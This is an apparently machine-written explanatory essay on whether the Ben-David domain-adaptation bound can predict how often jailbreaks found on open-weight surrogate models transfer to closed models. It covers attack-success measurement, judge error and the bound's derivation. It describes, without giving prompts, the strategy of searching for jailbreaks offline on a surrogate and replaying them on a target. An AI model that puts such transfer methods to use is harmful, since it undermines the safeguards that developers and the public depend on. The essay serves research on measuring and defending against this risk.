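# Does the domain-adaptation bound predict whether jailbreaks transfer from open-weight to closed models?

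## What is jailbreak transfer, and why try to predict it?

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to give help that its developer trained it to refuse. Jailbreak transfer occurs when a jailbreak found on one model also works on another. Developers and governments worry about transfer from open-weight models, which anyone can download, to closed commercial models, which nobody outside the company can inspect.

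A language model first learns to predict text from a very large corpus. Its developer then trains it to answer questions and follow instructions, and this second stage includes safety training. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) describes how developers train the model on examples of the answers they want, on preferences between answers, or on both, until it declines malicious and dangerous requests. This training works most of the time, and jailbreaks are prompts that exploit the cases where it fails.

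How easily someone can search for jailbreaks depends on their access to the model. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and inspect, such as Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. A closed model is available only through its developer's product or programming interface, so outsiders can send prompts and read replies but can't see how the model produces them. Someone can test millions of prompts on an open-weight model unobserved, whereas every attempt on a closed model passes through the developer's servers.

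Transfer gets around that obstacle. The attacker searches for jailbreaks on an open-weight model, the surrogate, without querying the closed model, the target, and then tries them on the target. In *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026) define a transferable jailbreak as a prompt that induces harmful behaviour in both models. This definition doesn't specify the denominator for a transfer rate. If half of a set of prompts work on the surrogate and a fifth work on both models, the transfer rate is 20% of all the prompts or 40% of those that worked on the surrogate. Papers report both kinds of figure.

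Cai and colleagues cite an early result in which prompts from two open-weight models succeeded more than 85% of the time on GPT-3.5, a closed model of that period. Success rates now depend heavily on the target. In *JailBound* (2026), which took its prompts from a single open-weight source, the closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI had the lowest rates. Transfer remains a current concern. On CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* in September 2026, Matt Fredrikson, who runs the security company Gray Swan, discussed jailbreaks that had transferred directly from small open-weight models to the most advanced systems.

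### How researchers score a jailbreak

All such figures are attack success rates (ASRs), the share of attempts that a judge scores as successful jailbreaks. ASR_S is the rate on the surrogate and ASR_T is the rate on the target. The definition of an attempt and the choice of judge can change the ASR by tens of percentage points.

A language model picks its words partly at random, so it may refuse a prompt on one try and comply on the next. Angell and colleagues therefore sampled ten responses to every prompt and had a judge score each from 0, for a safe or irrelevant answer, to 1, for a fully helpful and harmful one. They call the mean of the ten scores the jailbreak's strength and the highest score its success. A prompt that works only once in ten tries has low strength but may still have the highest possible success score.

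The gap widens with more samples. If each try has a 1% chance of working and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − 0.99^K. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, calculate that this is about 60% after 90 tries. After 392 tries it is 98%. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found a published comparison in which one method had an ASR of 0.89 and another had 0.31, but the first had 392 responses per request in which to succeed and the second had one. For the same reason, an ASR_S from ten samples is not comparable with an ASR_T from one.

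A judge decides whether each jailbreak worked. People can do this, but few research groups can have people read tens of thousands of responses, so the judge is usually a program. Early studies searched each response for stock refusal phrases and counted a success whenever they found none. Mu (2026) points out in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* that a response can avoid every such phrase and still be useless. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and Bowen (2024) found that the evaluation methods of the time significantly overstated success compared with human readers. One reason, they found, is that prompts that get past safety training tend to make the model less capable, so its answers are often poor. Most recent studies use a second language model as the judge, with written instructions on what counts as a success.

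The method used to judge success can greatly change the measured success rate. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight kinds of attack against three small open-weight models with 50 harmful requests. One kind succeeded in 144 of 150 cases (96.0%) under phrase matching, but in only 4 (2.7%) when a model rated how specific and convincing each answer was. When the researchers read one model's 50 responses, they found that 31 only restated the request, which is clearly not a jailbreak. Nobody has validated their stricter judge in this setting, so the 2.7% figure may also be wrong.

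Mu compared six common judges on two sets of responses that people had already labelled. The best judge, JADES, wrongly counted 5.8% of the failed jailbreaks in one set as successes, and 3.9% in the other. The judge from JailbreakBench, a widely used test suite, did much worse on the harder set, which contained no outright refusals. About 35% of the responses it passed as jailbreaks were failures according to the human labels. Mu ran this judge on a different underlying model from the original, so the figure reflects the judging method more than the original judge's performance. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected 6,642 human labels on the outputs of four open-weight models under attack, and found that four safety judges were only slightly better than chance on average. It labelled only responses that another judge had already flagged as harmful. This filter removes the plain refusals,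 which any judge gets right, so the near-chance accuracy describes the difficult cases that are left.

For transfer, the size of a judge's error matters less than whether the error stays the same from one model to the next. It often does not. *A Coin Flip for Safety* includes evidence that judges' accuracy depends strongly on whose outputs they are reading. Chouldechova and colleagues give the arithmetic for a single response per request:

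measured ASR = (true positive rate × true ASR) + (false positive rate × (1 − true ASR))

The true positive rate is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and the false positive rate is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. In their example, jailbreaks succeed on exactly half of the prompts for each of two systems, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. It is too lenient on the first system and too strict on the second, so the measured success rates are 60% and 46%. If the first system were the target and the second its surrogate, a reader would wrongly conclude that the jailbreaks work better on the target than on the surrogate they came from.

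A lenient judge distorts the measured ASR most where true success is rare. Suppose a judge recognises 90% of real successes and wrongly counts 10% of failures as successes. On a surrogate where 80% of prompts really work, the measured ASR_S is 74%, slightly too low. On a target where 5% really work, the measured ASR_T is 14%, nearly three times the true rate, and most of the counted successes are failures. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an earlier study in which two different judges often mistook the characteristic way Claude 2.1, a closed model, responded safely for compliance, a mistake they rarely made with other models. Any method of predicting transfer has to be checked against measurements with errors like these, so a prediction that differs from the measured ASR by ten points may be closer to the true rate than the measurement is.

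### Who wants a prediction

The developer of a closed model can test any jailbreak on its own system, but its time is limited, so it would like to know which prompts to try first. Public collections contain thousands of jailbreak prompts, and outside researchers keep finding more. In July 2026, Anthropic opened a programme for them to submit potential cybersecurity jailbreaks of its Claude Fable 5 model, and remarked that the field had no agreed framework for describing how severe a jailbreak is.

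Missing a single jailbreak can have serious consequences. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two closed models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company responded by disabling both for all its customers. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company understood the cause to be a reported jailbreak. In its view, the jailbreak was narrow and revealed no capabilities that other public models lacked. This is only Anthropic's account, and the statement does not suggest that the jailbreak had transferred from another model.

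Regulators face a different decision, which is how to weigh the risks of an open release. Public worry about these releases concerns what people may do with the open model itself, and CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, from October 2026, is typical. Transfer adds a second concern, because attackers can also use every open model to practise attacks on closed systems. To judge how serious this is, a regulator would need to know before the release how often jailbreaks from this particular model would work on the closed models in use. If they would work no better than jailbreaks from models already in circulation, the release adds little to the risk for closed models.

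Outside evaluators may have no practical way to test jailbreaks on a closed model. *A Coin Flip for Safety* left out closed models, partly because developers change or withdraw them without notice and partly because harmful queries frequently got accounts suspended. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) aims to make safety evaluation cheaper by predicting a new model's ASR from its behaviour and the known scores of other models. But this still requires enough access to observe the new model's behaviour.

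### What would count as a prediction

In its strictest form, the evaluator's question is whether a metric computed from the surrogate and public information can predict how often the surrogate's jailbreaks will work on the target before anyone queries the target. Angell and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no metric for predicting transfer success existed. What such a metric would have to do depends on who is asking, because "predict" can mean at least three different tasks.

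One way to predict transfer is to forecast a rate for a pair of models, for example that 30% of the jailbreaks found on a given surrogate will work on a given target. The regulator needs this kind of forecast. It is good if the measured ASR_T is close to it, and comparing the two across many pairs shows how far off such forecasts usually are.

Another is to rank prompts, which is all that a developer with a long queue needs. Angell and colleagues rank 10,329 prompts by strength on the surrogate and compute the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that works on the target ranks above a randomly chosen prompt that fails there. A value of 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. A ranking can be perfect whether ASR_T is 1% or 60%, so a regulator can't infer the rate from it.

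Some uses need even less than a ranking. Cai and colleagues first run incoming prompts through very small models and treat unsafe replies as a warning that the prompt may be an attack on the large model. Transfer rates between their models varied a good deal, but the warning still worked because ordinary prompts almost never drew an unsafe reply from the small models.

The most demanding use of a prediction is to guarantee a limit, such as that no more than 10% of these jailbreaks will work on the target, or no fewer than 20%. A company arguing that its system is safe wants the maximum, and someone arguing that an open release endangers closed systems wants the minimum. A forecast can miss by a few percentage points on average and still be respectable, but a guarantee has to hold for every pair of models it covers. A guarantee can also be true but too loose to be useful, such as a limit of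 at most 100%. A measured transfer rate doesn't provide a guarantee by itself. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) repeats a warning from the statistics of model testing that small evaluations leave wide margins of error. If 50 randomly drawn jailbreaks all fail on a target, the true success rate could still be almost 6% at the usual 95% confidence level.

A theorem can set a limit that holds for every case within its assumptions. The candidate answer here is a theorem that Ben-David and colleagues proved about classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories, when they move from one kind of data to another. The theorem caps a classifier's error on the new data at the sum of its error on the old data, a measure of how differently the two kinds of input are distributed, and the lowest combined error that any single classifier could achieve on both.

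## What does the Ben-David bound say, and where does each term come from?

*A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) introduces its theorem with the example of a spam filter. Someone trains the filter on email that current users have marked as spam or not spam, then wants to use it for a new user. The new user probably agrees with the others about what counts as spam, but receives different email and hasn't marked any of it yet. The question is how many mistakes the filter will make in the new inbox.

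In the theorem, a domain is a distribution over inputs and a rule that labels them. The current users' email and their judgements of whether it is spam form the source domain, with distribution D_S and labelling rule f_S. The new user's email and judgements form the target domain, with D_T and f_T. A labelling rule gives each email a number between 0 and 1, so it can represent messages that only some people would call spam.

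A hypothesis h is a classifier that labels every input 0 or 1, and the hypothesis class H is the set of classifiers under consideration. For a simple spam filter, H might contain every filter that gives each word a weight and compares an email's total weight with a threshold. The source error ε_S(h) is the probability that h disagrees with f_S on an email drawn from D_S, and the target error ε_T(h) is the same probability for f_T and D_T. Similarly, ε_S(h, h′) is the probability that two classifiers h and h′ disagree with each other on an email drawn from D_S. The theorem relies on being able to measure this disagreement without knowing which emails are spam.

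### A first bound

Theorem 1 of the paper is a simple version of the result:

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + d₁(D_S, D_T) + min{E_S|f_S − f_T|, E_T|f_S − f_T|}

The middle term, d₁, is the total variation distance, which is twice the largest difference between the two inboxes in the probability of any set of emails. It is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions that don't overlap. The last term is the average difference between the two labelling rules on source emails or on target emails, whichever is smaller.

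The proof starts with the filter's error on the current users' email, judged by their own standards. Judging the same email by the new user's standards changes the error by at most the average difference between the rules. Switching to the new user's email, still judged by the new user's standards, then changes the error by at most d₁.

Ben-David and colleagues expect the labelling difference to be small in practice, but they give two reasons for replacing d₁. First, nobody can estimate it accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. Two samples of email rarely share a message, so the set of exactly the messages in one sample appears to separate the inboxes completely, even if both samples came from the same inbox. Second, d₁ is stricter than necessary because it considers every possible set of emails. If nearly all of the new user's messages contain their name, d₁ is close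 to its maximum, even if no filter in H uses names.

### Measuring divergence with a classifier

The replacement considers only the sets of emails that some classifier in H can pick out. The H-divergence is

d_H(D_S, D_T) = 2 × the largest value, over all h in H, of |Pr_S[h(x) = 1] − Pr_T[h(x) = 1]|

It is never larger than d₁, and finite samples are enough to estimate it if H has a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is a standard measure of how flexible a class of classifiers is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that the classifiers can label in every possible way.

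The estimate comes from a classification task that has nothing to do with spam. Take equal numbers of emails from the current users and the new user, ignore whether they are spam, and find the classifier in H that best tells which inbox each one came from. If H also contains the exact opposite of each of its classifiers, then

estimated d_H = 2 × (1 − (error rate on source emails + error rate on target emails))

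Suppose the best classifier misattributes 30% of the current users' emails and 30% of the new user's emails. The two error rates sum to 0.6, so the estimate is 2 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.8. If the classifier does no better than chance, its error rate is 0.5 on each side and the estimate is 0. If it separates the inboxes perfectly, the estimate is 2.

The formula requires the best classifier in H, which is computationally intractable to find for most useful classes. Researchers instead use the error rate of a classifier trained in the ordinary way, and later papers call the result the proxy A-distance, or PAD. Imperfect training can only make the domains look more alike than they are. For example, if the trained classifier is wrong on 30% of examples from each domain but the best one would be wrong on only 20%, the estimate is 0.8 when it should be 1.2.

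### Disagreements and the joint error

The H-divergence limits how much the share of email that a filter flags can change from one inbox to the other. A filter's error is a different quantity, because it depends on where the filter disagrees with the correct labels. The theorem therefore uses a second class of classifiers, HΔH. For every pair h and h′ in H, it contains a classifier that outputs 1 where they disagree and 0 where they agree. The HΔH-divergence, d_HΔH, has the same definition as the H-divergence, but with this new class in place of H. It follows directly that for any two classifiers in H,

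|ε_S(h, h′) − ε_T(h, h′)| ≤ ½ d_HΔH(D_S, D_T)

If two filters disagree on 10% of the current users' email and the divergence is 0.4, they disagree on at most 30% of the new user's.

The first version of the theorem, in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2006), used the plain H-divergence for this term and assumed a single labelling rule for both domains. The plain divergence is not enough in general. For example, if H consists of straight lines that divide a plane in two, a pair of crossing lines disagrees in opposite wedges, which no single line can separate from the rest of the plane. A year later, Blitzer, Crammer and colleagues restated the theorem with HΔH in *Learning Bounds for Domain Adaptation*, describing this as "a small correction", and allowed the labelling rules to differ.

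The last ingredient is a classifier that can stand in for the correct labels, because the true labelling rules may not belong to H. The theorem uses the ideal joint hypothesis h*, the classifier in H with the lowest sum of source error and target error. That sum is the joint error:

λ = ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*)

If λ is large, no classifier in H does well in both domains, and a low source error is no reason to expect a low target error. The source data can still be informative. Blitzer and colleagues point out that the target labels could be the source labels reversed, as they would be for a new user who wanted exactly the email that everyone else calls spam. Reversing the old filter would then work perfectly, but λ would be large because no single filter could suit both the new user and everyone else.

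### The theorem and its proof

Leaving aside the error from finite samples, Theorem 2 states that for every h in H,

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH(D_S, D_T) + λ

The proof also needs the triangle inequality for classification error. If two classifiers disagree about an email, any third classifier must disagree with at least one of them. The rate at which the first two disagree is therefore at most the sum of the rates at which each disagrees with the third.

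Apply this on the target domain to h and the labelling rule f_T, with h* as the third classifier:

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_T(h*) + ε_T(h, h*)

The last term is the disagreement between h and h* on target email. It can't exceed their disagreement on source email plus the change between the two:

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_T(h*) + ε_S(h, h*) + |ε_T(h, h*) − ε_S(h, h*)|

Both h and h* belong to H, so the change is at most half the HΔH-divergence:

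ε_T(h) ≤ ε_T(h*) + ε_S(h, h*) + ½ d_HΔH(D_S, D_T)

Now apply the triangle inequality on the source domain, this time to h and h*, with the labelling rule f_S as the third:

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_T(h*) + ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*) + ½ d_HΔH(D_S, D_T)

The two errors of h* add up to λ, which gives the theorem.

Much of the bound's looseness can come from the third line, which replaces the actual change in disagreement between h and h* with the largest change for any pair of classifiers in H, including pairs nobody would use.

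The same argument works with the two domains swapped, so the source error is also at most the target error plus the same two terms. Together the two results give a range:

|ε_T(h) − ε_S(h)| ≤ ½ d_HΔH(D_S, D_T) + λ

Suppose the filter is wrong on 5% of the current users' email and the divergence is 0.4. Suppose also the best joint filter is wrong on 3% of the current users' email and 4% of the new user's, so λ is 0.07. The target error can then be at most 0.05 + 0.20 + 0.07 = 0.32. The lower limit is 0.05 − 0.27, which is below zero, so it adds no constraint. The filter may do better on the new inbox than on the old ones, or its error may be about six times as high. A large divergence widens the range but doesn't imply that the error is high.

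In practice the divergence has to come from samples. The full statement of Theorem 2 uses the divergence between m unlabelled inputs from each domain, and adds a term for sampling error:

4 √[(2v log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m]

Here v is the VC dimension of H, and δ is the acceptable probability that the bound fails because of unlucky samples. The bound has no such term for λ, which the theorem takes as given.

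### The product-review experiment

Ben-David and colleagues tested their theory on Amazon product reviews. The task was to distinguish positive reviews (four or five stars) from negative ones (one or two). The reviews came from five domains: clothing, books, DVDs, electronics, and kitchen and housewares. Each domain had 1,600 labelled reviews and between 5,000 and 6,000 unlabelled ones. The classifiers were linear and used counts of the 1,600 most frequent words and word pairs. Clothing was always the target, and each of the other four domains was used in turn as the source.

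The researchers trained each classifier on a mixture of source reviews and labelled clothing reviews, and varied how much weight the clothing reviews got. Another theorem in the paper extends the bound to such mixtures, and the researchers compared the classifiers' errors on clothing reviews with an approximation to this extended bound.

The approximation was a good guide in several ways, though the experiments covered only four sources and one target. More distant sources led to higher error on clothing reviews. On a scale from 0 (indistinguishable domains) to 1 (perfectly separable ones), Blitzer and colleagues give distances of 0.78 for books, 0.715 for DVDs, 0.447 for electronics and 0.336 for kitchen goods. Plotted against the weight on the clothing reviews, the approximate bound had much the same shape as the actual error, and the weight that minimised the bound also gave a low error.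 The approximation also implied that source reviews stop being useful, however many there are, once there are enough labelled clothing reviews (about 3,130 for a source as distant as DVDs), and the experiments showed the same pattern.

Ben-David and colleagues say their plots are not meant as numerical proxies for the true error, and for books and DVDs the distance alone was "well above 1/2". Labeling reviews at random gives an error rate of 1/2, so a bound above that doesn't even rule out a classifier that does worse than chance.

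The values they plotted were also not a valid bound, as the paper acknowledges. They estimated the distance with a linear classifier trained to separate the domains, which gives a lower bound on the H-divergence. That is itself a lower bound on the HΔH-divergence, but the theorem needs an upper bound. They ignored λ because they judged it negligible for this task, which is plausible, since words such as "excellent" and "defective" mean much the same in reviews of any product. But estimating λ generally requires labelled target data, and they note that anyone with enough of it would not need to adapt a source classifier.

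They also left out the sampling term, reasoning that the unlabelled samples were large. But a linear classifier with 1,600 features has a VC dimension of 1,601, so with 5,000 unlabelled reviews from each domain and δ = 0.05, the term is about 9.7, far above the maximum possible error rate of 1. Reducing the term to 0.1 would take nearly 100 million reviews from each domain. The paper acknowledges that it has far too little data for the theorem to give meaningful numbers.

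In their 2006 paper, Ben-David and colleagues trained a program on financial news to label words by part of speech, then tested it on biomedical abstracts. They compared three ways of representing the text: the original features, a random compression of those features, and a representation built with structural correspondence learning (SCL), a method that looks for features with similar roles in both domains.

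| Representation | Training loss on source | Estimated distance (0 to 2) | Error on target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original features | 0.003 | 1.796 | 0.253 |
| Random compression | 0.254 | 0.223 | 0.561 |
| SCL | 0.070 | 0.211 | 0.216 |

Random compression and SCL had almost the same distance, but one made more than twice as many errors as the other. The theorem can accommodate this, because random compression also did badly on the source. But adding the source loss to half the distance still gives the wrong order. The original features have by far the highest total, at about 0.90, yet their target error was close to the best. (The paper's text has random compression beating the original features, which its own table contradicts.)

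### Does divergence predict lost accuracy?

Later researchers used many more pairs of domains to test whether divergence predicts how much accuracy a classifier loses. In *To Annotate or Not?*, Elsahar and Gallé (2019) used 506 source-target pairs from 23 collections of reviews, and 56 pairs for part-of-speech tagging. They measured each classifier's drop in accuracy on other labelled domains and fitted a straight line relating the drop to a divergence. They then used the line to predict the drop on a new domain without using its labels.

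For reviews, predicting the loss from PAD worked fairly well. The predictions were off by 2.5 percentage points on average, compared with 5.2 for always guessing the average loss. Measuring the distance between the classifier's internal representations of the text, instead of the raw text, reduced the error to 2.15. For tagging, where losses varied less, guessing the average was off by 1.06 points. PAD did slightly worse, at 1.24, and the version using internal representations did better, at 0.89.

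They also tried to break the method by putting one fixed tag at the start of every source review and a different one at the start of every target review. The tags are unrelated to whether a review is positive, but they make the domains trivial to tell apart. PAD rose to its maximum for every pair, and its predictions became exactly as bad as guessing the average, with a mean error of 4.35 points for both. The internal version did no better overall, although it was more robust in deeper networks. A measure based on how confident the classifier was was still off by only 2.8 points. The theorem remains true, but half the divergence is now 1, so it no longer rules out any error rate.

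In *Domain Divergences* (2020), Kashyap, Hazarika and colleagues compared 12 measures of divergence over 130 combinations of source and target. PAD's correlation with lost accuracy was 0.48 for part-of-speech tagging, 0.43 for finding names in text and 0.54 for classifying reviews. If these are ordinary linear correlations, PAD accounts for about 18% to 29% of the variation in the losses. A much simpler measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two domains' word frequencies, had correlations of 0.41, 0.48 and 0.71 on the same tasks. Cosine distance, popular because it is easy to compute, had almost no correlation with the losses in tagging and reviews. No measure was best on all three tasks.

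The largest of these studies, *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* (Calderon, Porat and colleagues, 2023), is also the least encouraging. It covered more than 14,000 domain shifts, with 21 models and seven language tasks. It used the Jensen–Shannon divergence because Kashyap and colleagues had found that this measure usually correlated best with lost accuracy. For models trained further on the source domain, the correlation was 0.43 and 0.53 on two sentiment tasks, but between −0.02 and 0.09 on the other five. For large language models that saw only a few source examples in their prompts, it was never above 0.20.

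The difficulty of the target domain was a much better guide to lost accuracy. Calderon and colleagues measured difficulty by comparing a model's score when it learned and was tested on the source with its score when it learned and was tested on the target. The correlation between difficulty and lost accuracy was at least 0.79 on every task for the prompted models, and at least 0.86 on five of the seven tasks for the other models. Some of this correlation is arithmetic, because both quantities start from the same source score. But it also fits the theorem, in which a hard target domain raises λ because the best joint classifier can't make fewer mistakes on the target than the best classifier in H for the target alone. Measuring difficulty requires labelled target data, and the same requirement makes λ hard to estimate.

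### A valid bound and a good predictor

These studies test whether divergence predicts the true loss, either by coming close to it or at least by rising and falling with it. A bound guarantees only that the true error will not exceed it, except with a small probability that the bound allows for. The theorem does not imply that error rises with divergence, so the strength of their correlation neither confirms nor refutes the theorem. Nor does the theorem guarantee that a correlation found on one set of domains will hold on another.

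Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, measured accuracy and validity on 11 image datasets. They argue that bounds based on the H- and HΔH-divergence are usually vacuous, meaning too high to rule anything out, because they have to hold for every classifier in H, when in practice people care about only one, and have to allow for the worst possible labelling of the target. If a straight line can separate the source points from the target points, the H-divergence is at its maximum, even if the classifier labels every target point correctly.

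Rosenfeld and Garg instead consider a single classifier. They train a second one, the critic, to agree with it on the source data and disagree with it as much as possible on the target data. The critic's disagreement on the target, minus its disagreement on the source, replaces the divergence. The resulting bound is valid, up to sampling error, if the classifier's error rises from source to target by no more than this difference. They defend this assumption by noting that nobody chooses the true labels to make a particular classifier fail.

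They compared two versions of the bound with four existing methods that estimate a classifier's error from unlabelled data. The table leaves out classifiers trained to make the two domains hard to tell apart.

| Method | Average distance from true error | Share of cases where true error stayed within the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Four existing estimators | 0.07 to 0.11 | 12% to 30% |
| Critic using the network's internal features | 0.28 | 100% |
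| Critic using the network's outputs | 0.15 | 99% |
| Critic using outputs, without the sampling term | 0.08 | 76% |

The estimators predicted better on average, but they were too optimistic at least 70% of the time, and more so when the true error was high. The version that never underestimated the true error was off by 28 percentage points on average. Dropping the sampling term made the critic about as accurate as the estimators but removed the guarantee. For the classifiers left out of the table, the assumption is less plausible, and the bound based on the network's outputs held in only 75% of cases.

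Rosenfeld and Garg stress that no method can bound the error in a new domain without some assumption. They assume, among other things, that a single labelling rule holds in both domains, so their bound has no λ. *ODD* (Mishra and Liu, 2025) restores λ to cover the general case. It also changes the critic's training so that the critic is no longer pushed to disagree where the two domains overlap, which made the bound tighter in practice. But Mishra and Liu could not calculate λ without target labels, so in their experiments they also assumed a common labelling rule and set λ to zero.

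## What do the bound's terms become when the inputs are jailbreak prompts?

The theorem concerns one classifier and two kinds of data, whereas jailbreak transfer usually involves one set of prompts and two language models. To apply the theorem, we have to decide what counts as an input, a label and a domain. There are at least four ways to do this, and they give the divergence and λ quite different meanings. The theorem and its lemmas come from Ben-David and colleagues. Unless a source is named, the steps that apply them to jailbreaks are derived here from those results and are not published findings.

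### Prompts as inputs, responses as labels

In the most natural translation, each prompt is an input, labelled 1 if it jailbreaks the model and 0 if it doesn't. The labelling rule f_S gives the labels for the surrogate, and f_T gives those for the target. This matches how researchers measure transfer. Cai and colleagues define transfer using the same success criterion for both models, and Angell and colleagues gave the same prompts to each of 20 models. A hypothesis h is then a rule for guessing which prompts work. Its source error is the share of prompts it gets wrong for the surrogate, and its target error is the share it gets wrong for the target.

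Because both models receive the same prompts, D_S and D_T are the same distribution and the divergence is zero, whatever H contains. Angell and colleagues compared 380 pairs of models, counting each direction separately. The divergence is zero for every pair, so it can't explain why jailbreaks transferred better between some models than others. *Quantifying and Improving Transferability in Domain Generalization* (2021) makes the general point that the H-divergence depends only on the input distributions and not on the labels, which are the only thing that differs here.

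Ben-David and colleagues discuss this special case, though not for language models. They cite a 2008 paper by Crammer and colleagues in which every source has the same distribution of inputs but its own labelling rule. When the divergence is zero and all examples have equal weight, Ben-David's bound for several sources is nearly identical to Crammer's.

Without the divergence, the theorem reduces to ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + λ. Now consider a prompt that jailbreaks exactly one of the two models. Whatever h predicts, it is right about one model and wrong about the other, so every such prompt adds one mistake to h's combined total. This is true of every classifier, including the best joint one, so

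λ ≥ disagreement rate

where the disagreement rate is the share of prompts that jailbreak exactly one of the two models. The same result follows from the triangle inequality in the theorem's proof. On the remaining prompts the models agree, and h is either right about both or wrong about both. That gives an exact formula:

λ = disagreement rate + 2 × (share of prompts where the models agree and h* is wrong)

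If H contains a classifier that matches both models wherever they agree, λ equals the disagreement rate. The surrogate's own rule, f_S, is one such classifier.

Suppose there are 1,000 prompts. Of these, 900 jailbreak the surrogate, 300 of those 900 also jailbreak the target, and the other 100 fail on both models. The disagreement rate is 600/1,000, or 0.6. The classifier "every prompt works" is wrong about 100 prompts on the surrogate and 700 on the target. If λ equals the disagreement rate, the bound is

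0.7 ≤ 0.1 + 0 + 0.6

The limit is exactly right, but finding the 0.6 meant testing the prompts on the target. The limit is also looser when H is less expressive. If H contains only "every prompt works" and "no prompt works", the better of the two has a combined error of 0.1 + 0.7, so λ is 0.8 and the limit rises to 0.9.

The exact match also depends on the 100 prompts that failed on the surrogate failing on the target too. If they had all worked on the target, the target error would have been 0.6, but the disagreement rate would have been 0.7 and the bound 0.8. For the classifier "every prompt works", the bound exceeds the target error by twice the share of prompts that work only on the target, even with the smallest possible λ.

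An attacker would normally discard those 100 prompts and try only the 900 that worked on the surrogate. Angell and colleagues similarly call a jailbreak transferable if success on the source model implies success on the target. On these 900 prompts, "every prompt works" has no source error, and the models disagree exactly when the target refuses. The bound becomes

target failure rate ≤ 0 + 0 + disagreement rate

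Both sides equal 600/900, or about 0.67, because they are the same quantity. The inequality holds for any pair of models, so it can't predict whether jailbreaks transfer between them.

Other versions of the theorem have the same problem. In Ben-David and colleagues' simpler Theorem 1, the last term is the average difference between the labelling rules, which here is the disagreement rate. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) proves a bound that combines this term with a divergence based on classifiers. The bound is meant to avoid λ, which is usually intractable to compute and often makes the bound very loose. In the example, this version would give 0.6 even with the poorer H, but finding that number would still require testing the target.

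Randomness in the models' replies can also make the bound uninformative. The theorem allows labels between 0 and 1, so a prompt's label could be its probability of working on a single try. Suppose every prompt works half the time on both models. The models are then equally vulnerable, and the average difference between their labels is zero. But a classifier has to output 0 or 1, so it has an error of 0.5 on each model. This makes λ equal to 1, and the bound doesn't rule out any error rate on the target. A yes-or-no criterion avoids this problem. Angell and colleagues, for example, counted a prompt as successful on the target if the best of its ten scores reached 0.5.

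### A floor and a ceiling for the target's ASR

For the classifier "every prompt works", the error on each model is 1 minus that model's ASR. Substituting this into the theorem gives a minimum for the target:

ASR_T ≥ ASR_S − ½ d_HΔH(D_S, D_T) − λ

The maximum that a defender wants comes from the theorem with its two domains swapped. For "every prompt works", the swapped version is 1 − ASR_S ≤ 1 − ASR_T + ½ d_HΔH(D_S, D_T) + λ, which rearranges to

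ASR_T ≤ ASR_S + ½ d_HΔH(D_S, D_T) + λ

This ceiling also follows from applying the original theorem to a classifier that predicts every prompt will fail. The classifier's error on each model is that model's ASR.

When both models receive the same prompts, their ASRs can differ by no more than the disagreement rate. In the example of 1,000 prompts, the lower bound on ASR_T is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, which is its true value. The upper bound is 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5, which is useless because no success rate can exceed 1.

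The ceiling can help when few prompts work on the surrogate. If ASR_S is 5% on a broad collection of prompts and the models disagree on 10% of them, ASR_T is at most 15%. But the defender mainly worries about prompts someone selected because they work on the surrogate. For those prompts ASR_S is 1, so the ceiling is never below 1, however similar the models are.

On the selected prompts, a jailbreak transfers exactly when the models agree, so ASR_T equals 1 minus the disagreement rate. To show that few of these prompts transfer, a defender needs evidence that the models disagree often. An upper limit on λ can't provide that evidence, because a small λ means that the models mostly agree.

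### Why transfer can be better in one direction

The divergence, λ and the disagreement rate are the same whichever model is the surrogate. The transfer rate can depend on the direction because its denominator is the number of prompts that work on the surrogate. In the example, 900 of the 1,000 prompts work on the surrogate, and 300 of those are the only prompts that work on the target. If the models swapped roles, the transfer rate would rise from 33% to 100%, while the disagreement rate on the full set would stay at 0.6.

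On the selected prompts, the disagreement rate depends on direction. It is 0.67 among prompts that work on the original surrogate and zero among those that work on the original target. A symmetric measure gives one value for each pair of models, so by itself it can't predict both transfer rates when they differ. Angell and colleagues' similarity measure is also symmetric, so they averaged the results for the two directions before comparing them with similarity.

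Another source of asymmetry arises even when the two domains have the same correct classifier. Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning*, give an example in which the inputs are points on a line and the correct classifier divides them at zero. Points are scarce just above zero in the first domain and evenly spread in the second. A classifier that puts the boundary slightly too high therefore makes few mistakes in the first domain and many more in the second.

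In one version of the example, ignoring constant factors, the error in the sparse domain is the square of the error in the even one. A classifier with 1% error on sparse data could have 10% error on even data, while one with 1% error on even data would have only 0.01% on sparse data. Symmetric distances don't capture this difference. Hanneke and Kpotufe's alternative, the transfer exponent, describes how fast the target error can grow as the source error grows, and it can take a different value in each direction. *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Dong, Liu and Mao, 2025) also lists symmetry as a limitation of earlier measures that the transfer exponent overcomes.

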